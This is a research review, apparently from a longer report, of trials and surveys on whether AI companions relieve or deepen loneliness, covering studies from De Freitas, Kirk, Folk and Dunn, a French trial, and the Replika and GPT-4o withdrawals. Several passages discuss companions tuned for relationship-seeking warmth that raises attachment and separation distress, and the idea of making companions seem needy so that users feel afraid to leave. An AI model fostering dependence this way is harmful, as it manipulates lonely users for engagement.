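The strongest evidence that AI companions help comes from De Freitas and colleagues, who also audited how the apps respond when users say goodbye. For *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, they had online workers spend 15 minutes talking to an AI companion, talking to another worker, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among people who talked to the AI, and from 38.4 to 31.3 among people who talked to another worker. It did not change significantly among those who watched YouTube, and it rose by five points among those who did nothing.

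A fall of seven points is about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. Psychologists would call that a small effect, but it came after only 15 minutes. The evidence that the AI did as well as a person is weaker. The researchers excluded about half of their recruits, mostly for misunderstanding one confusing question, which left 54 people in the AI group and 46 in the human group. The falls in loneliness remained when the researchers included the excluded people, but a trial this small could easily miss a modest difference between the AI and a stranger.

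De Freitas and colleagues then ran a week-long version with a newer model that remembered earlier chats. The 314 people who finished felt 5.9 points less lonely, on average, after each day's chat than before it. Their loneliness also fell by 0.9 points a day over the week, but it fell by 1.4 points a day among 362 others who only answered the daily questions. The relief from each chat did not build up over the week. The abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2026 describes the effect as "momentary reductions in loneliness".

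To find out where the relief comes from, the team gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots built on the same model. One was a caring companion, one was a formal assistant that showed no emotion, and one was a basic bot that could only help with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and did not change significantly with the basic bot. People rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion, 25 with the assistant and 12 with the basic bot. In a statistical analysis, feeling heard accounted for more than twice as much of the companion's advantage over the assistant as conversational skill did. The companion's warmth clearly matters, but this split is only approximate because the caring instructions changed both factors at once.

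### Liking and wanting

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied a chatbot's warmth directly. The researchers took Llama 3.1, an openly available model, and identified a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, which includes joking, claiming to have feelings and experiences, and confiding in the user. Adding this direction to the model's activity makes it warmer and subtracting it makes it colder, so the researchers could set the warmth on a scale from −1 to +1. Users can persuade a chatbot to ignore written instructions about its manner, but they could hardly change this setting through conversation.

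The researchers ran two trials with 3,534 British adults. In the longer one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later. The researchers also randomly assigned whether people discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the AI remembered previous conversations.

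Addiction researchers distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but wanting can continue after liking fades, as when a gambler keeps playing a slot machine that is no longer much fun. Kirk and colleagues wanted to know whether a warm AI could produce a mild version of this.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown fonder of the cold ones. They never found the warm versions more helpful. The warm versions put people in a slightly better mood straight after a chat, but this benefit also shrank over the month.

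People's desire for the AI's company lasted better. To measure separation distress, the researchers asked people each week how far they agreed with the sentence "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Agreement averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose over the month with all versions, and faster with the warm ones. A month with a warm AI also made people about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, but a single session made no detectable difference.

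Attachment often deepens in a marriage after the early excitement fades, and people don't call that an addiction. Kirk and colleagues reply that partners in a healthy relationship also come to understand each other better. Their participants felt less understood by the AI as the weeks went by, especially if it was warm.

The result on future companionship is the most direct experimental support for the loop so far. Past use raised the demand for more, which is roughly what Becker and Murphy meant by addiction, but participants were only stating an intention. The separation distress is harder to interpret. Much of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI, and people can be sad to lose something without craving more of it. The difference was also modest, at six points out of 100.

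Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. That is below the 28% or so expected if the two changes were unrelated, since wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%. For most people, liking and wanting moved together. The comparison between groups is more informative, and it shows one more person with the pattern for every 23 who had a warm AI instead of a cold one. When the warm AI also discussed personal matters and the cold one discussed policy, there was one more for every 11.

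The extra attachment didn't come with better emotional health. After four weeks, the warm and cold groups scored the same on a combined measure of wellbeing, depression and anxiety. They also had similar levels of loneliness and social connection, and the margins of error rule out a benefit of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation. The trial compared a warm AI with a cold one, so it can't show whether people would have been better off with no AI.

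The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the AI's warmth did. Reliance means wanting to take problems to the AI between sessions, or acting on what it said. Talking about personal matters raised reliance by 8.6 points, while warmth raised it by 2.7, and the effect of topic grew over the month. Even a businesslike general-purpose assistant could therefore foster reliance if people confided in it every day. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. That may be because debating policy benefited people, as a non-randomised comparison with the single-session trial suggests.

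Participants could tell whether the AI remembered them, but its memory had hardly any effect on their attachment or health. Stored memories may still make a companion hard to leave after several years, when users have much more to lose.

### The dose curve and first impressions

Kirk and colleagues drew dose curves to show how people's responses changed with the AI's warmth. People found the AI most engaging, grew most attached to it and most wanted future AI companionship when warmth was set to about +0.5. At +1, where the AI displayed a great deal of emotion and talked as if it had lived a life, people liked it less and became less attached.

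The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model scored the equivalent of 0.28 on the dial, more than halfway from neutral to the setting that produced the most attachment.

Competition should stop companies from going far past the peak, because customers dislike a gushing companion. It doesn't protect customers below the peak, where extra warmth makes them both like the AI more and become more attached to it. A company that only wanted to please its customers would therefore settle near the level of warmth that makes them most attached.

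The usual way of training models adds to the problem. Developers collect people's judgements of short, separate conversations and train the model to produce whatever people prefer. On first impressions, the warm versions led by 11 points, nearly three times their lead after a month. First impressions therefore overstate how much people will go on enjoying a warm AI, though people still found the warm versions a little more engaging at the end. Developers could instead collect ratings from people who had used a model for a month, but that would be slower and more expensive.

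### Does the habit last?

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, examined what people did rather than whether they said they might seek AI companionship in future. They asked 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing the *New York Times* word games, and used daily screenshots to verify that they did.

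Four weeks after the trial ended, the researchers asked participants whether they had carried on. Of the 65 people in each group who replied, 40 had continued with the word games but only 14 with Replika, and 6 were still using it. This is good evidence that three weeks with a companion app does not hook most people, though a product can be harmful without doing so. The comparison is demanding, because the games offer a new puzzle each day and millions of people already play them out of habit. The researchers had also asked the Replika group not to tell the app anything sensitive, which may have kept some of them from getting attached.

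Guingrich and Graziano found no overall difference in loneliness, social health or relationships among the 155 people who finished. But each group had fewer than 80 people, and a trial of that size would more often than not miss an effect as small as the one De Freitas and colleagues found after 15 minutes.

One difference appeared during the trial. After one week and again after two, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to than the word-game players did (about 1.9 versus 1.5 on a five-point scale), but the difference had gone by the end. Guingrich and Graziano interpret it as a desire to connect with other people, which would be welcome if it led someone to ring a friend. A critic could equally call it an increased need for companionship, because the questions didn't cover whom people wanted these things from.

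People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but their scores on a separate measure of social health did not change to match. This is a reason for caution about surveys in which users say AI has helped them.

Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, who encouraged 89 people to have a daily personal conversation with a general-purpose or companion chatbot while 60 others used AI as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and came to like other people's company more.

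### A chatbot or a classmate

Ruo-Ning Li, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, and colleagues compared a chatbot with a low-cost human alternative. They assigned 296 first-term students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Some texted another first-year student chosen at random, some texted "Sam", a chatbot designed as an ideal supportive friend, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

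404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a classmate, and by about 2% among those who texted the chatbot, Sam, or kept a journal. Texting Sam improved students' moods more than journaling did, but two weeks later the Sam group was no less lonely than the journal group. Students who texted a classmate were the most likely to continue afterwards.

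De Freitas, whose own experiments found a chatbot as good as a stranger, objects that the human pairs had met briefly face to face before they started texting, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Memory made little difference in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, which weakens the second objection. The meeting may well have helped, but being able to meet is one of the advantages of a classmate, and a university copying the scheme could easily include a meeting.

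Li suspects the problem was that Sam didn't seem to need anything from the students. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to express empathy in return when they were texting a person. With a chatbot, Li said, "you never have the chance to give something back". If Li is right, companies might relieve loneliness better by making companions seem to need support, but doing so would also exploit the sense of duty that makes some users afraid to leave.

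Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, points out that students have plenty of people around them, and that a chatbot might help someone isolated more, such as an elderly person. Someone like that also can't count on a university to find them a texting partner.

### A month of daily conversations

In the best-known trial of heavier use, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

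Guingrich and Graziano report that, across the groups, people became slightly less lonely over the month and also socialised slightly less. Both changes would be expected if the AI relieved loneliness while displacing some human contact. But every group used the AI, so the trial cannot rule out that the changes would have happened without it.

People who spent longer with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. The design does not show that the extra time caused this. Participants were randomly assigned to voice or text but chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and people having a lonely month may well have talked more. The associations were also small. Critics can cite them as a warning, but they are observational evidence, like the results of a survey.

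A French trial with 12,365 participants, by far the largest here, provides the missing control group. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. People in the AI group became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, showed more signs of depression, and ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, adds that people enjoyed the conversations but spent less time with friends and family in person.

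This trial is the best evidence for the fourth premise because it shows displacement and increased loneliness together, and random assignment rules out the explanation that lonely people use AI more. On average, the AI relieved less loneliness than the lost human contact would have. The harm may still be slight, because a trial this large can detect a difference of about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which most people would never notice in themselves.

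It is also unclear how much of the harm comes from AI itself. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations may prolong rumination or reinforce grievances, leaving people less inclined to go out or call somebody. Writing about one's troubles in a notebook every day might have the same effect. Participants also had to talk about personal matters every day whether or not they felt like it, whereas most people turn to a chatbot when they have something on their mind.

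In a longer study described by PsyPost, by contrast, students who used Replika were less lonely and less socially anxious after one, three and five months than a comparison group with access to counselling and mental health events. The two groups were about equally lonely at the start, but they may have differed in other ways, such as how keen they were to become less lonely. The study is some evidence against the idea that months of use generally make people lonelier, though it is weaker evidence than the French trial.

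### Why the results differ

The table sets out the randomised trials in order of length.

| Trial | People and length | Compared with | Relief | Dependence or displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, single session | 227 after exclusions; 15 minutes | A stranger, YouTube, doing nothing | Loneliness down 7 points, as with a stranger | Not measured |
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, daily sessions | 676; one week | Answering questions only | Down 6 points after each chat, with no build-up | Not measured |
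| UBC Psychology | 296; two weeks | A classmate, a journal | Better mood; loneliness no lower than with a journal | Fewer kept it up than kept texting a classmate |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183; three weeks | Word games | No difference in loneliness | 22% carried on, against 62% for the games |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028; four weeks | A colder version of the same AI | Better mood after chats; no difference in health | Separation distress and interest in future companionship each up 6 points |
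| Fang and colleagues | 981; four weeks | Other modes and topics | Slightly less loneliness over time, with no control group | Higher among heavy users, but only as a correlation |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365; four weeks | Life as usual | None; loneliness rose | More dinners alone |
| Chandra and colleagues | 149; five weeks | AI use as usual | Greater liking for human company | More attachment, no more dependency |

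Relief looks strongest in the shortest trials largely because researchers measured it within minutes of a chat. In longer trials they asked about loneliness after several weeks, when the effect of the last conversation may have worn off. The two kinds of result are compatible, since Sam's users felt better after their chats but were barely less lonely after two weeks, and French participants enjoyed conversations that left them lonelier on average. Dependence takes time to develop, so researchers could not have found it in a 15-minute experiment.

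The trials also compare AI companions with different alternatives. Sitting alone for 15 minutes makes people lonelier, so almost any company should do better. A student who texts a classmate may gain a friend, which is far harder for a chatbot to match. The French trial used ordinary life as its comparison, which is somewhere between the two in difficulty. This comparison is the most relevant for deciding whether more people should take up AI companions, except perhaps those who would otherwise be alone.

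Together, the trials support a weak form of the claim about dependence. Warmth and personal conversation increase attachment, and repeated use can increase the demand for more. The one large trial with a proper control group found that use makes people lonelier, while smaller trials found no change.

### Volunteers and customers

All these participants used a chatbot because researchers asked them to, and few resembled the customers critics worry about. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, only 4% had been using AI daily for companionship or emotional support. People who seek out an AI companion may get more from it because they have fewer alternatives, or they may be more likely to become dependent on it. Guingrich and Graziano found that their more vulnerable participants reported no greater effect on their relationships, but that group had only 31 people.

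Most participants also talked for only 5 to 15 minutes a day, while Character.AI's users averaged two hours. Researchers could hardly ask volunteers to spend two hours a day with a companion for a year, especially if they suspected that the volunteers would lose friends as a result. And most of the trials used a chatbot the researchers had built or a general-purpose assistant, without the relationship levels, paywalls and notifications of a commercial companion app.

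When a trial ends each conversation after ten minutes, participants can't respond to a bad week by talking for three hours, so the trial misses another part of the loop. If the harm comes from people talking to the companion more as they feel worse, the trial's average result will understate the harm to the few who do.

None of the randomised trials lasted longer than five weeks, which is too short for most friendships to lapse. A widow's sister, for example, would probably put up with a month of missed calls. A better trial would recruit people who were about to subscribe to an AI companion, give half of them the app and ask the others to wait a year. However, anyone asked to wait could immediately download a rival app.

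## Surveys that follow users for months

Researchers who want to study real customers for a year have to let people choose the app for themselves. Several teams have done this by repeating surveys or reading what users post online. Their studies include the heavy users whom the trials mostly missed, but without random assignment, loneliness that people felt before using an app can look like an effect of the app.

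### Lonely before the download

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 adults in a town are lonely and score 7 out of 10 on a loneliness scale, while the other 800 score 3. A new companion app has no effect on loneliness but appeals more to lonely people, so 80 of them (40%) download it, along with 80 of the others (10%). The 160 users then average 5.0, and the 840 non-users average about 3.6. In a survey, users would score about 1.4 points higher than non-users, even though the app didn't make them lonelier.

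A researcher who had also surveyed the town before the app came out would see that the future users already averaged 5.0. Comparing people with their own past removes the effect of whatever stays the same about them, such as shyness, a disability or living far from family, but not the effect of things that change around the time they sign up. Perhaps 40 of the users downloaded the app because their marriages were failing, and they will be 2 points lonelier in a year with or without it. Or perhaps those 40 signed up at a low point and will recover by 2 points anyway.

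| What else happens (the app has no effect in any row) | Users before | Users after | Non-users, before and after | Apparent effect of the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.6 | None |
| 40 users' lives get worse | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 0.5 points lonelier |
| 40 users recover from a low point | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.5 points less lonely |

So the bias can favour either side. The widow who subscribed three months after the funeral may well feel less alone a year later because grief eases, and the app would get the credit. If the app had slowed her recovery, a before-and-after comparison could fail to show this.

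### A snapshot of Character.AI users

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Of these, 237 also donated their chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages. Only 11.8% of participants gave companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots, but 51% described the relationship with words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner".

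About 80% of the donated sessions involved emotional or social support, and 68% involved romantic role-play. The 80% figure probably overstates how much people confide in the app. The supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), gives examples of each category, and in one of the "support" chats the user asks "a wise and experienced being" for the strength to carry on a legacy, which sounds more like a fantasy story. People who donated their chats also disclosed more to the chatbots, and had lower wellbeing, than those who kept them private.

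Participants who mainly wanted companionship had lower wellbeing than other users, by about half a standard deviation. The gap was wider among those who used the chatbots intensively or disclosed a lot to them. Yet intensive use in general went with higher wellbeing. This may be partly because the measure of intensity covers more than time. It includes whether people are proud to tell others that they use chatbots, and contented people may find that easier to say.

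Comparing users with other users avoids some of the selection problem, but lonelier people can also use the same app differently. Participants with few close friends and relatives were more likely to use the chatbots for companionship. They also had lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that companionship use strengthened or weakened this link, so the chatbots did not detectably make up for missing friends or make the lack of them worse. That is less alarming than Stanford HAI's warning, in the headline of its article about the study, that companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users.

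### Four surveys in a year

A one-time survey can't show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) tried to find out by surveying adults in four countries four times, at four-month intervals. As Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. Half lived in the United Kingdom, 28% in the United States, and the rest in Canada and Australia.

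Each time, 26% to 30% said they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months. Social purposes could include asking for advice about a life decision as well as seeking companionship, so most of these people were probably not customers of companion apps.

People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to report more social chatbot use in the next, and when people's use went up, they tended to feel more isolated four months later. Together these results look like the loop that critics describe, but they rely on a single question about isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use later, but more chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

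A single question gives a noisier measure than a set of questions, and researchers who test several relationships will sometimes find one by chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that social connection is part of a fairly stable self-image, which chatbot use would probably not change, while feelings of isolation shift more easily. That is plausible, and it means the broader measure might have missed a real effect.

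The difference matters for the fourth premise because displacement should eventually make someone feel less connected to other people. If isolation rises while connection holds steady, the cause could be something other than displacement, such as a chatbot reminding people of what they are missing. That would still be a harm, but giving users more time for their friends might not fix it.

Only the path from loneliness to chatbot use appeared on both measures. Lonely people do seem to turn to AI, so selection is a real concern.

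Folk and Dunn also asked about major life events, including moving house, breaking up, starting a relationship and becoming a parent. None of these predicted more chatbot use later. This is some evidence against the second row of the table, in which a failing marriage leads people both to the app and to loneliness. It also doesn't support Becker and Murphy's idea that a stressful event can start a habit, at least for these events and at intervals of four months.

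Average social use did not change significantly over the year. A strong loop among the general public should have raised it, unless other people were cutting back at the same rate. But a loop can also level off quickly. In the earlier illustration, the man's use levelled off within weeks, so surveys four months apart would have missed the increase.

### A year later on Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions*, a follow-up study by much of the team behind the snapshot, better represents the customers critics worry about. The researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and contacted them again about a year later, when 439 responded. Most of the others had left the website where the researchers had recruited them. Of the 439, 108 had stopped using the chatbots.

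People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later. They also went on to use them more for companionship and confide in them more, even after the researchers controlled for how much they did so at the start. This fits the idea that a habit can deepen into attachment. But people who came mainly for companionship were no more likely to keep using the chatbots than those who came for other reasons, which does not fit well with the claim that companionship makes the app hard to leave.

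Use at the start had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later, once the researchers allowed for wellbeing at the start. What they found were indirect links. Someone whose use was one standard deviation more intensive at the start was, on average, 0.42 standard deviations higher at follow-up. Each standard deviation of use at follow-up went with wellbeing that was 0.08 lower. Multiplying the two gives:

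0.42 × (−0.08) ≈ −0.03

The path through human company is about as weak. One standard deviation more use at follow-up went with 0.17 less time with people in person, and each standard deviation of time in person went with 0.14 more wellbeing:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The indirect links were also between −0.01 and −0.02 for companionship use and for confiding in the chatbots. Effects of this size amount to a few hundredths of a point on the seven-point wellbeing scale, too little for anyone to notice in their own life.

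A bigger problem is that the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, when they also measured final wellbeing. They therefore know that heavy users saw less of other people, but not whether they had ever seen more of them. Suppose a man becomes depressed in the spring. By autumn he may be avoiding his friends, talking to a chatbot every night and reporting low wellbeing. His answers would fit the displacement theory even if the chatbot had caused none of this.

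One of the researchers' checks leaves this possibility open. They estimated use between the two surveys by combining the two measurements, and the link with wellbeing weakened as they gave more weight to the first. This could happen if people's current state were driving both their use and their answers about wellbeing, or if only recent use did harm.

Dropout may also have skewed the results. Heavier users and happier users were both less likely to return for the second survey, so the study lost a disproportionate number of heavy users who felt fine, which could make the app look worse than it is. The researchers corrected for dropout statistically, but they could use only what they knew about people at the start.

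### Before and after the first post

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Reddit data instead of questionnaires for the main part of *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, a study presented at the CHI 2026 conference on human–computer interaction. They looked for people who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep" and took each person's first post in a Replika forum as the starting date. Then they compared what that person wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after.

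The comparison groups were people who posted about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants such as Alexa, or about neither. The researchers matched 1,984 Replika users with people who had similar posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress beforehand. The voice assistant group had 5,657 matched people, and the other groups had between 5,849 and 6,770. In this quasi-experiment, the researchers imitated a trial's control group but did not decide who used the app.

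Software trained on forums about loneliness, depression and suicide then classified the posts. Compared with the control groups, the share of Replika users' posts that showed signs of loneliness rose by about half a percentage point. The share showing suicidal thoughts rose by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points, and signs of depression also rose. The paper also gives relative differences, which sound much larger. For loneliness, they range from 63% to 106%.

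Matching removes differences visible in people's earlier posts, and comparing changes removes fixed traits that the researchers could not see. Neither method accounts for a bereavement or a breakup in the same month as the first post, or for a change of subject. Someone who joins a forum where members discuss loneliness and AI partners will probably write more about loneliness, without necessarily feeling lonelier. The software was right about 90% of the time on test posts, so occasional errors caused by the new topic could be enough to produce a change of half a point.

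The date of a user's first post about Replika is also a poor estimate of when they started using it. Some people must have talked to Replika for months before they wrote about it, and some may have joined a forum because something had gone wrong with the app. For these people, the "before" year includes time when they were already using Replika.

Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, two of whom described very different effects. One young woman said she no longer saw the need for friends because Replika was enough. She had tried to put people first but kept ending up in bed, chatting with the app. A widower who kept running out of things to say to a friend used a chatbot to rehearse, which helped him get his thoughts in order.

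Talayeh Aledavood, who co-wrote the study, thinks the woman's experience reflects a general mechanism. In *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, published by the Finnish research institute HIIT, she says that a companion's unfailing support "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships", so people stop reaching out. If so, AI companions could begin to displace human relationships even when users have time for both. But according to the article, the findings don't settle whether relying on AI for emotional support does good or harm.

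### Who seems to benefit

Opposite outcomes like the widower's and the young woman's would cancel out in an average, so some researchers sort users into types. *Self-Expansion Through AI*, a November 2026 study, sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five profiles based on their answers about why they used it and how close they felt to it. The most attached group (6.5% of the sample) was the least lonely, averaging 2.6 on a seven-point scale. The group that treated the AI most like a tool (8.3%) was the loneliest, averaging about 4.1.

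This is the opposite of what a simple version of the loop predicts, although it comes from a single survey and the most attached group contained only about 30 people. People who are good at forming bonds may form them with both friends and software. The profiles also accounted for only 4% of the variation in loneliness. They accounted for 34% of the variation in how much closeness and care people felt from talking to the AI, but closeness to the AI was part of what defined the profiles. An AI companion could be satisfying company without making much difference to how lonely someone was overall.

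The number of hours people spent with the AI did not significantly predict loneliness in this study. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes also found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness among 404 regular users of companion chatbots. The predictors they found were neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), social network size and problematic use. They identified seven types of user, including the "fulfilled dependent", which suggests that some people rely heavily on a companion and are content with it.

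Some of the more encouraging results concern older people. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, China, those who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not. The difference was larger among people with few human ties. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older people living alone, in which frequent users of an AI smart speaker were less lonely after two months.

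This fits the earlier illustration, since isolated people have little contact to displace. It doesn't fit Zhang and colleagues' snapshot, where companionship use had no detectable effect on people with small networks. The difference may be due to age, since half of the Character.AI users were 27 or younger, or to the products. The Guangzhou survey also measured people only once, and older people who are coping well may be more willing to try new technology.

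Even in Guangzhou, users who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier. How people use the AI therefore seems to matter more than how many hours they spend on it. Dependence is also harder to interpret than hours, because loneliness may lead a person to depend on an AI companion, and questions about dependence partly measure the distress they are supposed to explain.

### The two halves of the loop

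The surveys support the first half of the loop, from loneliness to use, much better than the second, from use to more loneliness. Folk and Dunn found the first link on both of their measures, and Zhang and colleagues found that companionship use was more common among people with few close ties. Defenders of the products can accept this half, because lonely people would also be more likely to use a product that relieved loneliness.

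For the second half, the evidence is consistent with displacement but doesn't prove it. Folk and Dunn timed their measurements better than the other two studies, but their result depends on one question. The Character.AI panel links heavy use to less human company, but the effects are tiny and there is no record of how much company people had before. The Reddit study has a record of the year before, but only of what people wrote. Because these weaknesses differ, it would be a coincidence if each had produced the same false result, though a bad year in users' lives could have skewed all three.

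The French trial makes harm more believable, because a bad year cannot explain its results. The surveys make it somewhat more likely that the harm also occurs among people who chose the product, particularly those who depend on it emotionally. They give little reason to think that it affects most users or that the average harm is large. Researchers could learn much more by asking new subscribers how often they see other people, before their first chat and every month afterward. This would show whether users start spending less time with friends before or after they become lonelier.

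## What happens when the AI is taken away

Researchers can also test for displacement by taking AI away from people who already use it and seeing whether they return to human company. One team has done this in a randomised trial. Several companies have also taken AI away from their own customers, with no control group and usually little warning.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages from any device.

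Loneliness fell further in the 14-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the 50th to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. People in the 14-day group also saw more people in person and felt better supported, and the gap in daily social contact widened over the fortnight. They spent about as much time working as the control group. Their mood and general wellbeing didn't detectably change. Two weeks after they were free to use AI again, they were still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16 standard deviations.

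Few participants had been using ChatGPT for company. For 84%, productivity was the most frequent use, and a fifth had never used AI socially. When asked how their social lives had changed, about 42% of the 14-day group said things had improved, and another 42% noticed little or no difference. About 8% said they had turned to people for help they would otherwise have got from AI, such as asking a relative for a recipe, and 9% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions.

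Asking an AI for a recipe relieves no loneliness, so q in the earlier illustration is about zero and any human contact the AI displaces is a net loss. A practical assistant could therefore make its users slightly lonelier even if none of them become attached to it. An AI companion at least offers some relief for the contact it displaces.

This bears on the strict form of the first premise, that AI helps cause the loneliness it is sold to relieve. Evidence from Meta's antitrust case showed that AI-selected videos had replaced news from friends, but not that this made anyone lonelier. Zhao and colleagues have experimental evidence that ordinary use of AI slightly increases loneliness. Nobody has shown that people whom ChatGPT has made slightly lonelier then look for an AI companion, though they could also use ChatGPT itself for company.

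The trial was randomised, but its result could still be biased. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, so those who gave up AI for a fortnight may have reported less loneliness because they expected to feel more sociable. The control group also gave up AI for a day, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. People who kept to the 14-day block earned a bonus of $80, against about $6 for the control group, which probably helps to explain why 86% of the 14-day group finished but only 74% of the control group did. If the most sociable members of the control group were the most likely to drop out, the group would look lonelier than it was. The researchers reweighted the data to allow for dropout and got similar estimates, but reweighting corrects only for differences they had measured.

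The follow-up is also puzzling because the 14-day group said they were still using AI less, yet among those who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not differ significantly between the groups. The 14-day group may have got back into the habit of asking people for things, or the experience may have changed how they answered questionnaires.

The study's main limitation is that Zhao and colleagues admitted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week. Anyone in love with a chatbot would presumably have refused. OpenAI helped fund the payments to participants, but it had no say in the design, and the findings are hardly favorable to the company.

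### Companions that changed overnight

Companies have taken AI away from people who were much more attached to it. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) mentions a list of 30 such disruptions across platforms. The best-documented one began on 3 February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. The authority gave the company 20 days to comply and threatened a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue.

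Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024). Erotic roleplay was a subscription feature, and roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. Companions that had flirted with users for months now answered "let's change the subject". Users wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Eugenia Kuyda, who ran the company, later acknowledged that for many users "this abrupt change was incredibly hurtful", as Ingram reports in *People fall in love with all kinds of things including AI chatbots*. On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, the company let users who had signed up before 1 February return to the old version.

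GPT-4o was a general-purpose model, but some people had built companions on it. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the app's main interface. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the #Keep4o protest that followed, quotes a user whose companion was called Rui: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another user was "scared to even talk to GPT 5 because it feels like cheating", according to *OpenAI brings back ChatGPT 4o after users miss parasocial relationship with it*, an article reproduced by the research society ISPR. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew the model again in February 2026, and *Abrupt Termination*, an essay by a clinician, describes this retirement as final.

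Character.AI began ending open-ended chats for users under 18 in October 2025, after lawsuits over harm to teenagers. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) calls the ban much needed, but reports that several users described it as "absolute hell". These users could not pay to get the chats back, because the company excluded people by age.

### Measuring the mourning

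De Freitas and colleagues treated Replika's removal of erotic roleplay as a natural experiment. They compared 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023, before and after the change.

| Posts in Replika forums | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts per day | 22.9 | 140.9 |
| Positive posts per day | 24.0 | 60.1 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
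| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

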